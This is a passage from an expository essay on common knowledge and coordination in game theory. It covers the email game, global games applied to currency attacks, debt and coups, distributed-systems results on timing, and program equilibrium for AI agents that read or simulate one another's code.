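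Whoever is right about the physics, the comparison with boiling water is weaker than it looks. A toy formula with the right shape gives the proportion of vapour at a distance x above the boiling point as 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)), where N is the number of molecules. At x = 0.01, the proportion is 73% when N is 100, more than 99.99% when N is 1,000, and 100% in the infinite model. Finite systems therefore get closer to the infinite one as N grows, at every temperature except the boiling point itself. In the mail game, more messages never bring behaviour any closer to what common knowledge allows. In Norton's terms, the limit of the properties agrees with the property of the limiting system for the water, but not for the players. A physicist can therefore use the infinite model to predict what a real kettle does, but Sbardolini says we can't use common knowledge in this way.

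The drag on a ball in a moving fluid is a closer parallel. For a steady flow with no viscosity (internal friction), the standard equations predict no drag. Yet the drag on a real ball does not approach zero as the viscosity does. Ignoring friction is harmless for the sliding block but gives the wrong answer for the ball, so physicists have to find out which case they are dealing with.

### What a possibility proof is worth

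Sbardolini suggests that models with common knowledge can show how coordination is possible, even if they don't predict what people do. His main example is Lewis's work on convention. W. V. Quine had argued that language can't rest on convention, because people would need a language to agree on the convention. Lewis showed that people could settle on a convention without any explicit agreement if they had something like common knowledge. This answers Quine's objection even if no actual language began that way.

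Impossibility results such as Rubinstein's are useful for a related reason. They identify a set of assumptions under which people cannot coordinate. When people do coordinate, at least one of those assumptions must be false, though the result alone doesn't show which.

This is a reasonable defence of some philosophical and mathematical work, but economists usually want more. A central bank considering higher reserves wants to know whether they will make an attack on its currency less likely. Learning that traders could coordinate on leaving the currency alone does not help it much.

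### Which limit, and which assumptions?

Sbardolini's second premise is true of Rubinstein's game, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about people who lack common knowledge, partly because players with mutual knowledge of order n can behave differently in different games. After ten messages, for example, players can choose B if the exchange was limited to ten, but not if confirmations could have continued without end.

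The gap can also disappear if we approach the ideal through common p-belief. As p approaches 1, the players' behaviour can approach that of ideal players in every strict equilibrium. Sbardolini knows this result but doubts that it helps, because sceptics can adapt their arguments to target common p-belief too. The three versions of the game show suggest that this is only partly right. The players don't reach common p-belief with a high p when heights vary continuously, but they do when there are three very different boats. Lederman also objects that defenders of common p-belief still assume common certainty about something, such as how often people misjudge heights. This is a fair criticism of most models, so an economist who relies on common p-belief should also check what happens if the players are slightly unsure of the error rates.

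The premise also depends on what we assume about rationality. Rubinstein's players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If ordinary people never have common knowledge of anything, as Sbardolini believes, they don't have common knowledge of rationality either, so they can choose B, as in Lederman's models. Sbardolini sets this option aside and discusses ideal and ordinary people separately. But the question was whether ideal people approximate ordinary ones, and a model in which ordinary people have common knowledge of rationality is unrealistic.

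We should therefore draw a more limited conclusion than Sbardolini does. The mail game proves that assuming common knowledge is sometimes a harmful simplification, but not that it always is, or that people who have common knowledge must differ from us in kind. Whether the ideal case is a good guide depends on the game, the prediction and how the real players fall short.

### Getting one prediction instead of two

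Economists who study financial crises have used the discontinuity by adding small private errors to their models, which then give one prediction where common knowledge would allow two. Morris and Shin attribute the problem of multiple equilibria to two assumptions that theorists make for convenience. The first is that the state of the economy is common knowledge, and the second is that each person is certain what the others will do in equilibrium.

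Suppose each trader in a currency attack pays t to attack and gains D if the currency falls, which happens if at least a proportion a of the traders attack. When a is common knowledge, all attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria for any a between 0 and 1. When each trader instead observes a with a very small private error, a trader who is just undecided thinks every turnout is equally likely, so the chance of success is 1 − a. Traders therefore attack if (1 − a)D is greater than t. If a devaluation is worth 10 cents per dollar and attacking costs 2 cents, they attack whenever success requires less than 80% of them, but if the cost doubles, that threshold falls to 60%.

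Larger reserves raise a, since more traders must then attack to bring the currency down. Morris and Shin find that, in the limit of small errors, slightly larger reserves help only by changing traders' expectations. The extra reserves never defeat an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but they make traders less willing to start one.

Some predictions of this kind are surprising. In Morris and Shin's model of debt, a project succeeds if the proportion of lenders who withdraw is less than θ/z, where θ is the state of the economy and z measures how much withdrawals hurt. A lender who stays gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 otherwise, while one who withdraws gets collateral worth κ. An undecided lender puts the chance of success at θ/z, so lenders withdraw whenever θ/z is below κ. Better collateral makes withdrawing more attractive and failure more likely. The table shows the value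 of the debt before anyone knows θ, if z = 10 and θ has a standard normal distribution.

| Value of collateral, κ | Chance that the project fails | Value of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Lenders with collateral worth 0.2 are therefore worse off than lenders with none. If θ were common knowledge, an economist could not derive this result without first deciding which equilibrium the lenders would choose. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows how much a prediction can depend on how a model selects an equilibrium. Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs, which Morris and Shin also describe, has a similar trade-off. A bank that pays more to customers who withdraw early insures them better against sudden needs, but makes a run more likely.

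### Estimating a model of coups

Economists have rarely fitted global games directly to historical data. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) do so for coups d'état in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. They treat each country in each year as a separate game with two stages. In the first, everyone observes b, the benefit of joining a successful coup relative to the loss from joining a failed one. If b is not positive, there is no attempt. Otherwise, in the second stage, each potential participant receives a private signal of the regime's strength, θ, and decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the proportion who join is at least θ.

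If θ were common knowledge and between 0 and 1, everyone joining and nobody joining would both be equilibria. If participants instead observe θ with vanishingly small errors, an undecided participant puts the chance of success at 1 − θ, so joining is worth b(1 − θ) − θ. Everyone therefore joins if θ is below b/(1 + b), and nobody joins if θ is higher. If participants gain as much when a coup succeeds as they lose if it fails, it succeeds against regimes with θ below 1/2. If they gain three times as much as they lose, it succeeds against regimes with θ below 3/4.

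The data cover 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021. Coups were attempted in 839 of them and succeeded in 376. Baker and colleagues estimate how b and θ depend on features such as income, growth and democracy. They then use the 5,076 country-years with complete data to calculate how history might have differed if one feature had been one standard deviation higher and everything else had stayed the same.

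| Case | Coup attempts | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 398 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 | 163 |
| More "coup-proofing" of institutions | 398 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 173 |

The most intuitive result, the 7% fall in attempts with more democracy, has little to do with coordination. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever b is positive, whatever people believe about each other, so the estimate of how democracy affects attempts comes, in effect, from an ordinary regression. The global game matters only for whether an attempt succeeds.

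Coup-proofing institutions, which are designed to prevent coups, are associated with more successful coups, the opposite of what one would expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments in danger adopt more of these institutions, in which case the third row doesn't show what would happen if a government introduced them. Better information doesn't noticeably change either total. It mainly reduces the number of coups that fail despite mass participation, from three to about one, but three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

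In the version with vanishing errors, either everyone joins or nobody does, so every failed coup in the data must be one that nobody joined. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also estimate a version in which the errors can be larger. They have no direct data on participation, so they assume that fewer than 10% of potential participants joined the coups recorded as conspiracies and more than 90% joined those recorded as popular. All 198 conspiracies failed, while 71 of the 82 popular attempts succeeded.

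In this version the errors typically have a standard deviation of about 1.75. That is below 2.51, the highest value that guarantees a single equilibrium, but it is not small. The range of θ in which coordination matters is only 1 wide, and participants know θ to within a standard deviation of 1 before they receive a signal. So the single equilibrium here arises because participants are very unsure how strong the regime is, not because they are very close to common knowledge.

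It also depends on the assumption that the standard deviation of θ around its expected value is 1. Baker and colleagues chose this value to fix the scale, but θ is already on the same scale as the proportion of people who join. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the limit on the errors would fall from 2.51 to about 0.63. More generally, the estimates assume that there is only one equilibrium, so they can't be evidence that there is. Baker and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which global-game predictions received only limited support and level-k reasoning often fitted better. They present their historical calculations as illustrations of the method, not as firm conclusions about what causes coups.

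### Checks before trusting an ideal-agent prediction

A modeller can begin by calculating how confident each player must be that the others will do their part. In the game show with the $100 penalty, this threshold is 1/11. The two players' thresholds add up to well under 1, so the prediction that both will press holds despite any small doubt about the payoffs, provided the players share a prior. With the $2,000 penalty, the thresholds add up to 4/3, and the prediction depends on details that the ideal model leaves out.

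In that case the next step is to establish what the players can observe together. An economist studying a bank run could ask whether depositors learned of the bank's losses from a televised announcement, from friends or from their own dealings with the bank. After an announcement, a model with common knowledge may be a good approximation, although it will often have more than one equilibrium. If the news spread privately, a global game is probably better.

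It also helps to try several imperfections, since different ones can lead to different actions, as in the A/B game. If every plausible imperfection leads to the same action as the ideal model, the modeller can use the ideal model with some confidence. If they lead to different actions, she needs evidence about which imperfections the real players have, which a more precise analysis of ideal players won't provide.

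A theorem may guarantee that ideal behaviour is a good approximation if doubts are small enough, but they may have to be extremely small, as in the centipede game with a hundred moves for each player. The modeller should therefore calculate how large a doubt must be to change the prediction, and compare it with the doubts real people are likely to have.

Predictions about the direction of a change are often safer than predictions about what people will do at a particular moment, as they were in the experiments by Heinemann and colleagues. But it is risky to rely on this too much, because in the debt model even the direction of the effect of better collateral depends on how the lenders settle on an equilibrium. When a conclusion depends on how an equilibrium is chosen, the modeller can recalculate it under another plausible rule, such as that lenders stay unless the project is certain to fail.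 Under that rule, better collateral no longer makes failure more likely, and the value of the debt rises steadily with κ.

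## Designing AI agents that must coordinate

Unlike an economist studying people, an engineer building an AI agent has some say in how it behaves. The agent may carry out a plan its designer chose, or make its own choices as events unfold, and this difference largely determines which theorems about ideal agents apply to it. Morris and Shin draw this distinction and argue that approximate coordination is much easier for agents that carry out a designer's plan.

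### Keeping to a rule

Suppose a designer gives Ann and Bob a fixed rule for the mail game, in which each message has a 1/10 chance of getting lost. Ann chooses B whenever the venture is sound, and Bob chooses B if his computer has received at least one message. Both ignore later confirmations. When the venture is sound, Ann's first message arrives 90% of the time, so she gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average and Bob gets 0.9. Ideal self-interested players with the same computers get 0 each.

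Agents that follow the rule show no discontinuity. If a message is lost with probability ε, their average payoffs are 1 − 3ε and 1 − ε, and both approach 1 as ε approaches 0. Morris and Shin find that this kind of rule is the best available if messages are reliable enough. When messages are less reliable or frauds are rarer, a cruder rule can do better. For example, when ε = 1/10 and the chance of a fraud is below 1/6, the two agents' total payoff is higher if Bob chooses B even without a message.

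This designer cares about average performance. If a designer must instead guarantee that neither agent ever acts alone, the two generals impossibility theorem applies, even to obedient agents. Morris and Shin note that computer scientists often want a guaranteed minimum level of performance rather than a good average.

If Ann is free to reconsider, she will break the rule, because choosing B without a confirmation loses her 0.58 on average. Choosing A in those cases raises her overall average from 0.70 to 0.81. Bob now sometimes chooses B alone, so his average falls from 0.90 to 0.63. If he responds by waiting for a second message, his average rises to 0.73 and Ann's falls to 0.57. Each revision raises the average of the agent that makes it but lowers the other's by more, and the sum of the two falls by a tenth each time. If the revisions never stop, neither agent ever chooses B.

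Making Ann plan ahead does not remove the temptation. Even before any messages go out, she prefers a plan to wait for a confirmation, provided Bob keeps to his part of the rule. It does help if one agent cannot break the rule and the other knows this.

| Who must follow the rule | Ann's average in a sound venture | Bob's average in a sound venture |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Only Ann | 0.70 | 0.90 |
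| Only Bob | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If Ann alone must follow the rule, Bob follows it out of self-interest, because he can infer from a message that she is choosing B. It is enough for him to be more than two-thirds sure that she must follow the rule, whatever she would do otherwise. The designer of the informed agent can therefore get the whole benefit without controlling the other agent, as long as the commitment is believable.

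An agent that learns from its own results could drift away from the rule without any strategic reasoning, because choosing B without a confirmation loses money. A designer who trains both agents can prevent this by rewarding each for their total payoff. Suppose Ann has received no confirmation and Bob is following the rule. If she chooses B, the total is 2 with probability 9/19 and −2 with probability 10/19, or −2/19 on average. If she chooses A, there is a 9/19 chance that Bob is choosing B alone, so the total averages −18/19. She therefore keeps to the rule and chooses B. This fits Morris and Shin's observation that the paradox arises only when agents cannot commit themselves and have different objectives. Always choosing A is still an equilibrium for agents rewarded this way, but a designer who sets their initial behaviour can start them on the rule instead.

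### Agents with noisy sensors

In the investment game, where each player sees θ with a small private error, following a rule and choosing for oneself differ just as much. Self-interested players invest only if their signal is above 1/2, but a designer who wants the highest total payoff should tell both agents to invest whenever their signal is above 0.

Suppose both agents use the same cutoff. When θ is near the cutoff, one agent may invest alone, which gives it a payoff 1 lower than if both had invested. Moving the cutoff changes the values of θ at which this happens but not how often it happens, since every value of θ is equally likely. The designer can therefore ignore this loss when choosing the cutoff and set it at 0, above which investing together gives a positive payoff. If θ is 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, agents that follow this rule get almost 0.4 each. Self-interested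 players each invest 16% of the time, usually alone, and lose 0.07 on average.

An agent with a signal just above 0 would rather not follow the rule. It thinks the other agent is about equally likely to invest or stay out, so it expects to lose about 1/2 by investing. The rule therefore suits a fleet with one owner, but not agents that each pursue their own profit.

Engineers have used global games to model robots that divide up tasks and radios that share a channel. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2025) extends the theory to agents whose sensors count discrete events, such as the arrival of photons or molecules. Each agent sees only its own count and decides whether to activate. The payoff from activating increases with the number of other agents that activate, and it also depends on the state of the environment. If every agent could see the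 state exactly, the only equilibria without random choice would be for all of them to activate or for none to. Vasconcelos and Touri give a condition under which agents with noisy counts have an equilibrium in threshold policies, where each agent decides whether to activate by comparing its count with a fixed threshold.

Such a policy is easy to build into a cheap device and requires no communication. Finding the right threshold is harder. The exact calculation is impractical for a large finite group, so Vasconcelos and Touri compute the threshold for infinitely many agents. This is another idealization, which a designer would want to check by simulating groups of the actual size. They prove that an equilibrium exists but do not rule out others. They point out that earlier work on this kind of sensor optimized all the agents' policies jointly, which does not show that self-interested agents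 would adopt them.

### When messages arrive late

Engineers can often make delivery almost certain by resending a message until it gets through, but then they can't say exactly when it will arrive. This uncertainty about timing is enough to prevent common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it must become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant. Halpern and Moses conclude that no new fact can become common knowledge in a real network whose clocks and delivery times are even slightly uncertain.

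Yet real networks coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. They define weaker versions of common knowledge by changing when everyone has to know the fact, and match each with a weaker kind of coordination.

| When everyone knows | What agents can do | What the network must provide |
|---|---|---|
| At the same instant | Act simultaneously | No uncertainty about timing |
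| Within a fixed delay of each other | Act within that delay | Delivery to everyone within that delay |
| Eventually | All act sooner or later | Delivery at some time |
| At a stated time on their own clocks | Act when their clocks show that time | Delivery by that time |

For example, suppose Ann's message takes at most two seconds to arrive, and her clock and Bob's differ by at most one second. She writes in the message that she is sending it at 12:00:00 and that it will arrive by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When Ann's clock shows 12:00:03, she knows that Bob knows the contents when his clock shows the same time, that he knows this about her, and so on at every level. If their rule is to act at 12:00:03 on their own clocks, they begin within a second of each other.

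Databases that store copies at several sites work in a similar way. The sites record a transaction at slightly different times, so their records briefly disagree. Designers accept this risk because the records soon match. Halpern and Moses add that agents can safely act as though they had common knowledge if none of them will ever receive information that contradicts it.

The weaker notions of common knowledge do not help if messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can then guarantee even that both generals will eventually attack if one does. Messages also cannot produce knowledge within a fixed delay if they can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

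Agents can still coordinate on something that would happen without any messages. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, two machines with synchronized clocks each send "OK" at every tick, but stop if an expected "OK" does not arrive. If one machine misses a message, it goes silent, so by the next tick the other also knows that something has failed, even though the channel is unreliable. Two agents could use this method to shut down together when contact fails, but they cannot use the same channel to guarantee that they start together.

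All these guarantees assume that agents follow a protocol. In Morris and Shin's game without a shared clock, self-interested generals never attacked, however short the delay. Gonczarowski and Moses describe a more favourable case. Two generals without clocks want to attack at sundown, and each must begin preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary who is certain to arrive within one to two hours. In one equilibrium, the first general begins preparing when he sends the emissary, and the second begins when the emissary arrives.

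The generals never have common knowledge in the usual sense, but they do under Gonczarowski and Moses's more permissive definition. That definition requires two events, one for each agent, such that neither ever happens without the other. Here the events are sending and receiving the message, and they may be hours apart. In a variant where the message may take too long, the first general waits for an acknowledgement before preparing, and the two events are sending the acknowledgement in time and receiving it. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if a failed attack is infinitely bad, the best equilibrium in any game in this family is for each general to attack as soon as this kind of common knowledge arises.

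This result is consistent with Morris and Shin's because the games differ. Gonczarowski and Moses's generals share every gain and loss and only have to meet their deadlines, whereas in Morris and Shin's game a general who attacks early bears the loss alone. The new definition also requires guaranteed delivery, so it is not satisfied in the mail game, where Bob may never receive a message Ann sends. Gonczarowski and Moses think it should not be satisfied there, since the mail game also lacks the benefits of common knowledge. They mention a more permissive notion by Friedenberg and Halpern, which concerns what each agent believes if and when it acts. This notion can hold even in the mail game, and it suits agents that share a plan.

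### Agents that simulate one another

A commitment helps only if the other agent has reason to believe it. Unlike people, software agents can back up their promises by showing their source code. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Each would rather take the dollar whatever the other does, so both end up with $1 when they could have had $3. If each player instead submits a program that gives the $3 when the other program is an exact copy and takes the $1 otherwise, both get $3, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most $1.

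This equilibrium requires the two programs to match exactly. If one programmer adds an inconsequential space, the programs defect against each other. There is therefore a discontinuity at the limit here too, since even the smallest difference between the programs ends cooperation.

A program that responds to the other program's behavior rather than the text of its code would avoid this problem. It could simulate the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one inside it and neither program finishes.

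In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without simulating anything with a small probability ε, which here has nothing to do with lost messages. Otherwise, the program simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends the first time one of them cooperates without simulating. Every simulation further out then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate.

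The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 for ε = 1/10 and 99 for ε = 1/100, so a smaller ε takes more computation. For any positive ε the programs finish with probability 1 and always cooperate, but at ε = 0 they never finish. An imitator therefore succeeds only if it has some flaw, however small.

Such a program also gives others a reason to cooperate. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability q. It then receives cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so its average payoff is

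$$(1-q)+3\bigl(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\bigr)=1+3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)q .$$

Suppose a program playing a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The opponent's expected payoff then rises with q, the probability that it cooperates, if ε is below 2/3. With ε = 1/10, an opponent that always defects gets $1.30 on average, and one that always cooperates gets $3. Against a constant defector, the simulating program gets $0.90 on average, ten cents less than it would get by defecting too. Oesterheld compares the simulating program to the tit-for-tat strategy in repeated games.

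The method breaks down with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a program that simulates two others starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations each time it runs. If ε = 1/10, that average is 1.8, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one player chosen at random doesn't always help, because a program that sees a player defect can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

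Cooper and colleagues repair the method by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so every branch eventually ends, even if the programs' makers chose different values of ε. With this shared randomness, the players can achieve in equilibrium any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. Without it, programs based on simulation cannot achieve everything that exact copies can.

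However, reading each other's programs does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the A/B game, two programs that always choose A are also in equilibrium.

### Proofs instead of simulations

A program can also predict another without running it. LaVictoire, Mihaly Barasz and four co-authors studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A theorem in mathematical logic by Martin Löb implies that two such programs will cooperate with each other, rather than wait for each other forever or find no proof and defect.

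By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and X would be true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove X, and the programs find the proof and cooperate.

This argument assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch showed that it also holds for programs that search only up to a fixed length, if that length is large enough. Sufficiently powerful real provers therefore behave like ideal ones, whereas a simulator with a tiny positive ε behaves differently from an ideal simulator with ε = 0.

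A proof-searching program tolerates differences in how programmers write their code, but it must be able to prove something about the other program. Cooper and colleagues warn that this may be difficult or impossible if the other program is a large neural network. Simulation requires only the ability to run the other program, so it is more practical for agents based on language models.

### Agents from different makers

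A company that builds all the agents in a system can give them one protocol and reward them for a joint result, but agents from different companies may share neither a protocol nor any code. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists open problems in the field, including how to design communication protocols that agents have an incentive to follow.

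Program games describe such agents only if the makers disclose how their agents work. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. He acknowledges that a maker can also deploy an agent without saying anything about it, in which case none of these equilibria is available. Even makers who publish everything are unlikely to write matching programs if they work separately or at different times.

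Two makers could choose different methods for their agents and still get $3 each, provided each can inspect or run the other's program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that simulating programs and several kinds of proof-searching program cooperate with one another. One of the proof-searching programs also checks that its opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects. The check can't require certain defection, because a simulating program occasionally cooperates with any opponent.

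There is still no agreement on how much variation a robust program should tolerate. If another agent cooperates 95% of the time, it is unclear how severely to punish it for the remaining 5%. Superficial signals of cooperation can also easily mislead. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

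Running a competitor's agent raises practical problems that the theory leaves out. A company may refuse to hand over a valuable model, and an average of nine nested simulations could be expensive if each requires a long language model run. Each side must also be sure that the other is using the program it published. Pairing copies of the same model may not help either, since GPT-5.2 coordinated less well in the light game when it knew that its partner was a copy.

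A simpler approach is for makers to publish a short rule, such as "choose B after one message", and let outsiders check whether their agents follow it. In the mail game, this can work even if some makers announce the rule but secretly program their agents to wait for a confirmation. Bob still does better by acting on one message than by waiting for a second if at least 37% of the agents he deals with follow the rule. If his loss from choosing B alone were 5 instead of 2, about 68% would have to follow it.

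Each maker has a reason to cheat, because an agent that secretly waits gets 0.81 instead of 0.70 in a sound venture. If too many makers cheat, Bob will start waiting for a second message, and the payoffs will begin to fall as before. Inspectors could prevent this without reading any code by checking how often an agent chooses B when a confirmation doesn't arrive.
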